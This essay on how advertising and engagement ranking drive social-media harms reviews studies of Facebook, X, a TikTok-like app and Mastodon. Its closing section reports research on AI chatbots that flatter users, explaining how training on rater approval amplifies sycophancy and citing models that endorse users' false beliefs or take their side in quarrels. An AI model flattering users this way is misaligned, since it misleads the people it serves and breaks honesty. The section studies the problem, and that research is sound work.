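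Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26 per cent in a year. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), all but about $1.5 billion came from advertising. Users saw 10 per cent more ads and the average price per ad rose by 14 per cent, and these two increases account for nearly all the growth.

Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, add an effect missing from the formula. Advertising makes a company answerable to advertisers and shareholders, so it tends to put them first when their interests conflict with users'. Ethan Zuckerman was an early employee of Tripod, a 1990s web-hosting company that tried dozens of ways to make money, including subscriptions and branded T-shirts, before advertising got it funded.

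### Ranking by predicted engagement

Most platforms have far more posts than anyone could read, so they must choose which to show first. Many rank posts by engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. For each post, software predicts how likely a particular user is to like, reply to, share or linger over it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

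The weights a platform gives to different reactions strongly affect what its users see. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, report that in 2018 Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the same user has a 2 per cent chance of liking a political insult and a 5 per cent chance of arguing with it, the insult scores 0.02 + 1.5 = 1.52. The insult ranks higher, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. Facebook's real formula was more complicated, with multipliers for how well people knew each other, but any system that scores angry comments the same as friendly ones has this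 problem.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured tweets that people did not want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much tweets normally vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but among political tweets they preferred the unranked ones.

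Ranking by engagement gave people roughly what they wanted on most subjects, but not on politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered only two weeks.

Asking users what they want is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility both fell, but hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, had more encouraging results. The feeds that participants put together themselves contained about as many opposing views as the engagement-based feed, and differed from it even more than a random selection did.

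Companies have a practical reason to rely on engagement, since users click constantly and seldom fill in surveys. A subscription service has the same click data and could also rank by it. Advertising strengthens the incentive because the company also sells the engagement.

### Facebook's 2018 change

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would change the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Research suggested that contact with friends was good for people and that passively watching videos might not be. *Facebook Now Prioritizing Friends' Posts Over News Items* (Preimesberger, 2018) reprints his post, in which he said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to go down. The share price fell by about 5 per cent the next day, apparently because investors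 believed him. At the end of the month Fortune (2018) reported that the changes had cut time on the site by roughly 5 per cent.

In the invented service above, a 5 per cent cut in time would cost $250,000 a day, so this looks like a company giving up revenue for its users' sake. Internal documents show a second motive. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. Losing 5 per cent of its users would cost a platform as much as losing 5 per cent of their time, and lost users are harder to get back than lost time. An employee in a training video gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

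Facebook used the point system to measure meaningful interaction, and it had some of the intended effects. Tests in August 2018 found that the decline in comments had slowed and that more people were using Facebook each day. Users also found material from close friends more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the new formula. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they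 tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

These people had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would like to blame someone else for it. However, Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions. They wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the formula rewarded.

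Staff then proposed remedies, including an end to favouring posts predicted to travel through long chains of reshares. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content about health and civic matters, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

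Facebook defended the 2018 change. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would exploit any formula, so the company employed a team to limit the damage. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing long before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the ranking for causing the divisions, but it doesn't explain why the company held back a remedy that had worked in tests.

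Ranking may have helped cause the decline in personal posts that the 2018 change was meant to reverse. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes another internal document, a presentation from May 2018. In it, an employee argued that ranked feeds let people add distant acquaintances as friends without having to see their dull posts. People then had large audiences of near-strangers, the employee argued, and shared less about themselves. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and Facebook's data scientists never settled why personal posting had declined.

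The case is good evidence that a company can keep a harmful design because it raises engagement, but weaker evidence about the role of advertising. Facebook accepted a loss of viewing time to keep its users, and a subscription company would also worry about losing users. Still, Cameron and colleagues note that Meta has warned investors for years that lower engagement could harm its revenue. A company that charges a flat fee would have less reason to give that warning.

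### Why a platform might aim ads at the people they mislead

The Facebook case concerns what people see between the ads, while *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) analyses the ads themselves. In its model, a platform offers entertainment, a firm sells one product, and each user tries to learn from an ad whether the product suits them. Ads produce some false positives, meaning that they make a good impression on users the product doesn't suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, but naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how carefully the company has targeted them.

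Suppose the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 60 per cent of the people it suits and 40 per cent of the people it doesn't, but naive users think it impresses only 20 per cent of the people it doesn't suit. The table shows users' estimates of the probability that the product suits them.

| | Before the ad | After a good impression | After a bad impression | Average after the ad |
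|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sophisticated users** | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| **Naive users** | 50% | 75% | 33% | 54% |

The ad helps sophisticated users choose better but doesn't increase their average demand for the product, so the seller gains nothing by advertising to them. Naive users trust good impressions too much, so the ad increases their average demand, and the seller will pay for that increase.

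Sophisticated users lose too, because the seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and the number of units a user buys is 100 times the estimated chance that the product suits them, minus the price in dollars. Without ads, the most profitable price is $30, at which a user buys 20 units and the seller earns $400 per user. If half the users are naive and all of them see the ad, the most profitable price rises to about $31, which sophisticated users also pay even if they never saw the ad. The seller's profit rises to about $443 per user, and the platform can charge the seller nearly all of the extra $43.

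Ads take time away from entertainment, which limits how many the platform can show. But naive users overestimate how useful the ads are, so they put up with more of them. The most profitable advertising plan shows as many ads as naive users will tolerate. Sophisticated users won't tolerate that many, so they leave, or buy an ad-free subscription if the platform offers one.

The platform prefers this arrangement to a subscription for everybody when false positives are common enough. A larger share of sophisticated users makes the arrangement less attractive to the platform, because the seller cannot raise its price as much without losing them as customers. Sophisticated users therefore partly protect naive ones. Under a pure subscription, both groups are as well off as they would be without the platform, because the fee equals what the entertainment is worth to them. With heavy advertising,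 both are worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

Competition between firms doesn't solve the problem, because ads weaken price competition. If two firms sell identical products and nobody sees an ad, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost. When users see ads, some come to prefer one product and some the other, so each firm can raise its price without losing all its customers. In some cases, prices end up higher than a single seller would have charged without ads.

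In the model, competing platforms undercut each other's subscription fees until the fees reach zero, which leaves advertising as their only source of income. A platform that offered fewer ads would attract few naive users, because those users think they are learning something from the ads. Competition reduces the number of ads somewhat, but platforms still have an incentive to aim ads at the people the ads mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues use these results to argue for taxing digital advertising.

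### How much the model leaves out

The model treats the time each user spends on the platform, and the content shown between ads, as fixed. It therefore explains why a company might show too many ads, but not why it would fill a feed with arguments. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a company paid by advertisers may also have reason to offer more addictive or upsetting content.

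Two other assumptions make the results unusually clear. The first is that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, which is why ads to sophisticated users earn nothing. With other demand curves, these ads could earn something. The second is that naive users always err towards optimism. If bad purchases taught them to distrust ads, advertising would become less profitable, although Acemoglu and colleagues find that the main results still hold when new users keep arriving quickly.

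Joshua Tucker, a political scientist who notes that online advertising is not his field, discussed an earlier version of the model at a conference. His most basic question, in *Comment*, is why people should learn more from seeing more ads. In the 2025 version, more ads raise the chance that a user sees a given ad at least once, and repeats add nothing. Tucker also asks why sophisticated users would pay to avoid ads that they could learn from or ignore. In the model, they pay because the ads take up time they would rather spend on the entertainment.

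His point about networks is harder to answer, because the model fits a streaming service better than it fits Facebook. People join social media because other people are there, and they make the content as well as consume it. If heavy advertising drove away half the users, the rest would have less to read, and the company would have to take that loss into account.

Ads may also be less effective than the model requires. The marketing researchers Proserpio and Wilbur cite a study of 563 advertising experiments on Facebook, in which a typical campaign produced between zero and three extra purchases or other responses per thousand people who saw it. In the worked example above, naive users buy about 15 per cent more. Effects as small as Facebook's would barely change the price of most products, unless a few people account for most of the response.

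### What users get from advertising

The strongest argument for advertising is that it lets everyone join without paying. A social network is more useful when more people join, as Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman point out. Even a fee of $1.50 a month would keep some people out, and their friends on the network would lose contact with them.

Ads can also be worth seeing. Proserpio and Wilbur cite research finding that people used a search engine less when it showed fewer ads, and older research finding that magazine readers valued good advertisements. People tend to find ads helpful when they are looking for something to buy and annoying when they are watching a film. Even in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an ideal planner would generally show some ads, though fewer than the platform does.

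Advertising does not always reward extreme content. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a platform that earns a fixed sum from advertisers for each user. Users vary from mild to extreme, extreme users get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. When the company removes posts, it loses the users who wrote them but may gain milder users who had stayed away.

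In a model of content moderation, with one plausible set of values, 83 per cent of people use a platform that removes nothing, and the mildest 17 per cent stay out. If the platform removes the posts of the most extreme 11 per cent, everyone else joins, which raises the user base to 89 per cent. Consistent with the theory, Zuckerberg said in 2019 that Facebook would spend $3.7 billion, 5 per cent of its revenue, on moderation.

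In the same model, advertising has mixed effects on moderation. When both kinds of platform moderate, the advertising-funded one is less strict, because a subscription platform can charge people more for a more pleasant service. The advertising-funded platform may also gain nothing from more accurate moderation software, so a company that blames its failures on imperfect technology may have little reason to improve it. The model ties revenue to the number of users, so it leaves out the extra revenue from arguments that keep people scrolling.

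### Why the ads come later

Many platforms started with few or no ads. The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for how he thinks platforms get worse. In his account, a platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once they would find it hard to leave, it makes the service worse for them to please business customers such as advertisers. When those businesses depend on it too, it offers them worse terms and keeps the gains for its owners.

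The revenue formula helps explain why the same company can have good reason to avoid ads in its first years and add them later, without any change of ownership or character. Raising the ad load from 20 ads an hour to 24 increases revenue only if users cut their time by less than a sixth. Users might cut their time by a third on a new service they can easily leave, but by only a twentieth on an established one where they have their friends and years of photographs.

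Proserpio and Wilbur collect examples of technology leaders who changed their minds about advertising. In 1998 Google's founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", but in the last quarter of 2024 Google's advertising revenue was $72.5 billion. In 2009 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called advertising the price of an unremarkable product, and in 2024 Amazon earned $56 billion from it. Reed Hastings promised in 2015 that Netflix would never carry ads, but Netflix introduced them in 2022.

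Unlike Doctorow, they argue that as a platform grows, it accumulates so many products or videos that people struggle to find anything, and a prominent position becomes valuable enough to sell. These ads need not make the service worse, since a relevant one can help someone search. Doctorow's account fits better when companies push useful results down the page to make room for paid ones. Both accounts predict that successful platforms will eventually sell ads, but Airbnb and the games shop Steam had not done so by 2025. Wilbur has promised to give $5,000 to a charity of Proserpio's choice if Airbnb's revenue growth has dropped below 5 per cent by March 2030 and it still sells no advertising.

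## Do a platform's harms disappear when the ads or the ranking do?

If ads or engagement-based ranking makes a feed quarrelsome or hard to put down, removing the cause should leave users better off. Researchers have tested removing each for randomly chosen users. They have also hidden hostile posts, reordered feeds and paid people to leave Facebook.

### Facebook without ads

Since 2013 Facebook has withheld almost all ads from a random 0.5 per cent of its users, who are assigned to the group when they open an account and aren't told. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used this group to measure how much the ads bother people. In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from this group. They offered each user a single amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. They carried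 out a small random share of the choices with real money, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

Users without ads valued a month of Facebook at a median of $31.95, and users with ads valued it at a median of $31.04. The 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance, and the data make it unlikely that ads lower the value of a month by more than about $3. Users with ads had spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook in the week before the survey, possibly because clicking on ads took them to other sites.

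Five of the seven authors worked for Meta at the time of the research. The company gains if ads look harmless, but an outside experiment gave a similar result. For *Essays on Economics of Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev recruited American volunteers to install a browser extension, which hid nearly all of Facebook's ads from some of them. For six weeks those users saw about 2 ads for every 100 posts and comments, while users with an unaltered feed saw about 14. They looked at 9 per cent more posts and comments, but the sum they wanted for leaving social media for four weeks didn't change. The extension did not work on phones, where the volunteers did about half of their Facebook browsing.

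These experiments measure the nuisance of ads but not the effect of the business model, because nobody in them used the Facebook that might exist if it had always been funded by subscriptions. Facebook's engineers tune the feed to hold the attention of the 99.5 per cent of users who see ads, and the ad-free users got the same feed. Their friends, and the publishers and politicians they followed, were writing for the same likes and comments.

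The ad-free users also spent about 10 per cent more time on Facebook. Ads take up people's time, which discourages use much as a small fee would, so removing them increases use. If the problem is that people can't put Facebook down, removing the ads and leaving the feed alone would make it slightly worse.

### Feeds without ranking

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, report that these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends, but on both services they saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political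 attitudes or their dislike of the other party (affective polarisation).

Other experiments in the same project changed the feed in different ways and had similar results. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes one that removed most reshared posts for three months. Users saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but they were no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes a test on 23,377 people whose feeds showed about a third less from sources that shared their politics. They saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed.

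Critics offered reasons why the experiment might have missed a real effect. In Stars and Stripes (2023), Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked Facebook's internal documents, objected that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would have flooded a chronological feed. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed was probably milder than usual. The experiment also changed what participants read but left everyone's incentives for writing posts the same.

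In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, that the effects of ranking last after someone turns it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the study. Those who switched to the chronological feed didn't change their views.

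Switching in the other direction, from the chronological to the ranked feed, did change some political views. People who switched became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and people began following conservative activists it had shown them. They would have kept seeing those activists in a chronological feed, so an experiment that turns ranking off can underestimate the effect ranking has already had.

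Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party. The comparison is also imperfect, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. The rightward shift may be partly due to the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, as well as to the pursuit of attention, although researchers had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts before he bought it.

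A much larger test, in India, involved people who had not volunteered for a study. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an app similar to TikTok to replace the ranked feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while another 6 million kept the ranking. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer posts that abused or threatened minorities, mainly Muslims, but they also spent 35 per cent less time on the app. A company that makes its money from users' attention is unlikely to accept that loss willingly.

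The average combines opposite effects. With a random feed, users who had previously seen the most hateful posts saw 49 per cent fewer, while those who had previously seen the fewest saw about 13 a month, compared with 10 under the ranking. The ranking had shown more hateful posts to people who responded to them and fewer to the rest. Users with random feeds were also 18 per cent more likely to share a hateful post when they came across one, and those whose exposure to hateful posts fell most reported spending more time on other apps.

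Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. But when the experiment began, the app had already been learning from these users and choosing what to show them for some time. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that ranking could have produced some of those tastes.

### Hiding or demoting hostile posts

A company can also keep ranking posts but change what the ranking favours. In a second experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors used a browser extension to hide rude or abusive posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Over six weeks it hid about 7 per cent of what those users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9.2 per cent, and the number of Facebook ads they saw fell by 27 per cent. They spent part of that time on sites the extension did not alter, such as Reddit. Their own writing also became less abusive,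 by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter.

People may click on abuse without enjoying it. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. In a later task, people seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Posts that merely contained swearing did not have this effect, and readers found them more entertaining than clean versions. A platform that counts clicks can't tell hateful posts from entertaining ones.

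Companies may lose less engagement by demoting hostile posts than by hiding them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds. Those people rated supporters of the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group, whose feeds contained more such posts, rated them about 2.5 degrees colder. The experiment detected no change in how long the 1,256 participants stayed or how often they liked or shared posts, though it was too small to detect slight changes.

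The effect also appears over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning and demoted insults, and another added news from 95 reputable outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. They did not affect support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the alternatives showed them news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

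Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If that rise is real, X's feed was more divisive than it needed to be to hold people's attention, and the profit motive can't explain the extra divisiveness. The participants leaned Democratic, and the extension changed their feeds only on desktop computers, so the effects could be larger or smaller across all X users.

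Hiding abuse reduced Facebook use much more than reordering the feed did, perhaps because hiding posts leaves people with less to read. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. This suggests that companies lose little by demoting hostile political posts, but more by removing every rude comment.

Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this, it mostly spared readers attacks on their own side. But breaking ties between equally scored tweets in favor of the less hostile one reduced hostility without crowding out tweets from the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform with thousands to choose from might do better or worse. They also cite a workshop where 18 specialists from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers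 in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service, which gives companies some commercial reason to ask users what they want.

### Leaving altogether

Paying people to quit a platform removes the ads, the ranking and the other users at once. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, their policy views became less polarised, and their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Many used Facebook less even after the payments stopped.

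Gauthier and colleagues suggest that quitting changed people's politics, when a chronological feed had not, because quitting cut them off from the accounts they followed. A larger follow-up weakens that explanation. Allcott and other researchers repeated the experiment with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election and found effects on polarisation close to zero. The emotional benefit was smaller too, at 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. A later field experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), also found the trade-off described in its title.

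### Services without ads

Services without advertising can show whether the same harms occur, although these comparisons are looser than experiments. Subscription services also compete for people's time. In 2017, when Netflix carried no ads, Reed Hastings said its competitor was sleep, and Netflix starts the next episode automatically. But because Netflix charges a flat fee, it has a weaker incentive to increase viewing time than an ad-funded platform does. Ads can also push people towards paying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of ads for 21 months. Listeners who heard more ads listened less and were more likely to buy subscriptions.

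A platform can contribute to harm without ads or engagement ranking. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than 20 people. WhatsApp belonged to Facebook, but it sold no advertising then and had no feed to rank. Users forwarded the rumours themselves, and the ease of forwarding was part of the cause. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, and said this cut forwarding by about a quarter.

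Non-profit services avoid some of the problems of commercial platforms but share others. Mastodon, developed by a German non-profit, is a network of separately run servers that has no ads and shows people posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. In 2023 Thiel and DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched about 325,000 posts from the network over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. Volunteers moderate many Mastodon servers, while Facebook pays its moderators from advertising revenue, so removing the ads from a large platform like Facebook would also remove the money for its moderation.

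Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a simple social network with no ads or engagement algorithm. A language model played the users, giving each a political profile based on American survey data. The users could only post, repost and follow. They still clustered with others who shared their politics, a few accounts gained most of the followers, and the more partisan users got more attention.

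The suggested mechanism is a loop in which people repost what provokes them, the reposts reach new readers, and some of those readers follow the writer, who then reaches more people. Larooij and Törnberg also tried six remedies, most of which helped only a little. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme accounts stand out more.

The simulation shows that such a loop is possible without an advertiser or an engagement algorithm, but it can't show how strong the loop is among people. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of online argument, so the simulated partisans may be exaggerated. They also lack jobs, offline friends and other reasons to log off. The simulated network had the same repost and follow buttons as commercial platforms, so the experiment did not test whether a company with different aims would have designed them.

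### The dispute over teenagers

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the sharp rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, from the early 2010s. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other things changed too. Orben and Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents.

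Haidt and his allies reply that this figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They say the link is stronger for girls who use social media for several hours a day. But that may be partly because unhappy girls turn to social media more.

Facebook's early years provide better evidence on cause because it opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't yet have it. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook had little advertising then and introduced its News Feed only in 2006, so neither ads nor ranking can account for the early harm. However, the students were mostly adults, and the service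 was very different from the video apps teenagers use now.

Experts also disagree about the word "addiction". After juries found against Meta and YouTube, the technology blogger Mike Masnick, who opposes the lawsuits, quoted the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Nesi thinks addiction may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but not for most children. She also says that using the word precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because the claim about the small group has driven the legal action.

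A small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. If 5 teenagers in 100 became worse off by one standard deviation and the other 95 did not change, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. That is about the size of the effects in the 2020 deactivation experiments, where the benefit of leaving Instagram went mainly to women under 25. A small average could also reflect a slight effect on everyone, and distinguishing the two requires studies that follow the most vulnerable teenagers. The experiments also paid adults to leave while most of their friends stayed. If the main harm to teenagers is that a whole school's social life has moved online, one person's departure won't undo it.

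### Which harms follow the ads

Some harms come from the ads themselves. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta's staff had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. A platform without ads would not have that problem, would not profit from aiming misleading ads at the people most likely to believe them, and would not need to collect data for targeting. Ads also annoy users, but the ad-free experiments suggest that this harm is small.

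Platforms amplify anger and abuse because they pursue attention. Hiding toxic posts reduced viewing time on Facebook. A subscription company that ranked posts by the same clicks would also amplify toxic ones, though it would have less reason to. Nobody has compared two similar social networks, one funded by ads and one by subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of this harm would remain without ads.

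Other harms come from users and the connections between them. They include the rumours on WhatsApp, the students' comparisons with one another, and some of the demand for hateful posts in India. Company decisions still affect these harms, as WhatsApp's forwarding limit did, but a different source of revenue would not remove them.

A platform can also trap people because their peers use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for a month. Most wanted to be paid if everyone else stayed, but many would have paid to have everyone at their college leave together. So someone who asks for $31 to give up Facebook may be asking for compensation for being left out.

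## Are the harms of AI chatbots and agents driven by the market or by how models are trained?

Social media companies mostly choose which of their users' posts to show, while AI companies produce the text themselves, using models whose behaviour depends on training. A chatbot's faults can therefore come from its training as well as from the company's business. Developers train a model by adjusting it to raise a score, called the training objective, and market incentives can affect which score they choose.

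Market incentives and training methods can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan. The developer may have wanted honest answers but trained the model on people's ratings, and people rated praise more highly. Or the developer may know that the model flatters people and leave it alone because flattered users come back more often. The company's response once it learns of the flattery is better evidence of the cause than the chatbot's answer, because a company that made an honest mistake has a reason to change the training, while one that wants the return visits has a reason to leave it alone.

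### How training on approval produces flattery

The best-studied case is sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a model that can predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then prompts the model, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

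People can't score millions of answers by hand. Developers therefore ask them to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when the people doing the comparing slightly prefer agreement. In a simplified version of their result,

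odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before training × r^β

Here r is the odds that a rater prefers an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, and β is how hard the developer trains the model to raise its score. If raters prefer agreement in 60 of 100 comparisons, r is 60/40, or 1.5. The table shows how often a model would agree with a user's false belief.

| Before training | Raters' preference | After training, β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
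|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 60–40 for agreement | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| **40%** | 60–40 for correction | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| **1%** | 60–40 for agreement | 1.5% | 3% | 7% |

If raters mildly prefer agreement, training can turn a model that usually corrects people's false beliefs into one that usually agrees with them, even if nobody at the company wants that. The same training makes the model more honest when raters prefer corrections. Training has much less effect on a model that almost never agreed with false beliefs beforehand.

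To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They then used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

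How much raters favour agreeable answers depends on who the raters are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three large collections of human comparisons. In one, paid workers chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, with the rest ties. In another, which drew on people in five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Groups of raters differed more when users made mistaken moral claims. In those cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

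Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings are a weaker cause of flattery than many researchers think. That is true of the ratings themselves, but the table shows that strong training can magnify a weak preference. They also found two other causes. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and telling a judge to reward qualities such as supportiveness, rather than play them down, raised inappropriate agreement in a small model by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the qualities most likely to have this effect. In a separate test, adding a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Companies sell personalisation as a feature, so a commercial decision can increase flattery without further training.

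Schneier and Sanders class sycophancy as a technical problem, and developers have technical ways to reduce it. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a false belief can stop training from adding to the problem. In the 60–40 example, a penalty of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5, would leave the model agreeing 40 per cent of the time, as before. They have not tested their version, though they cite earlier work in which similar penalties reduced sycophancy. Detecting agreement reliably is hard because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them.

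### Would a company want less flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have little reason to make their models less sycophantic. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all the posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

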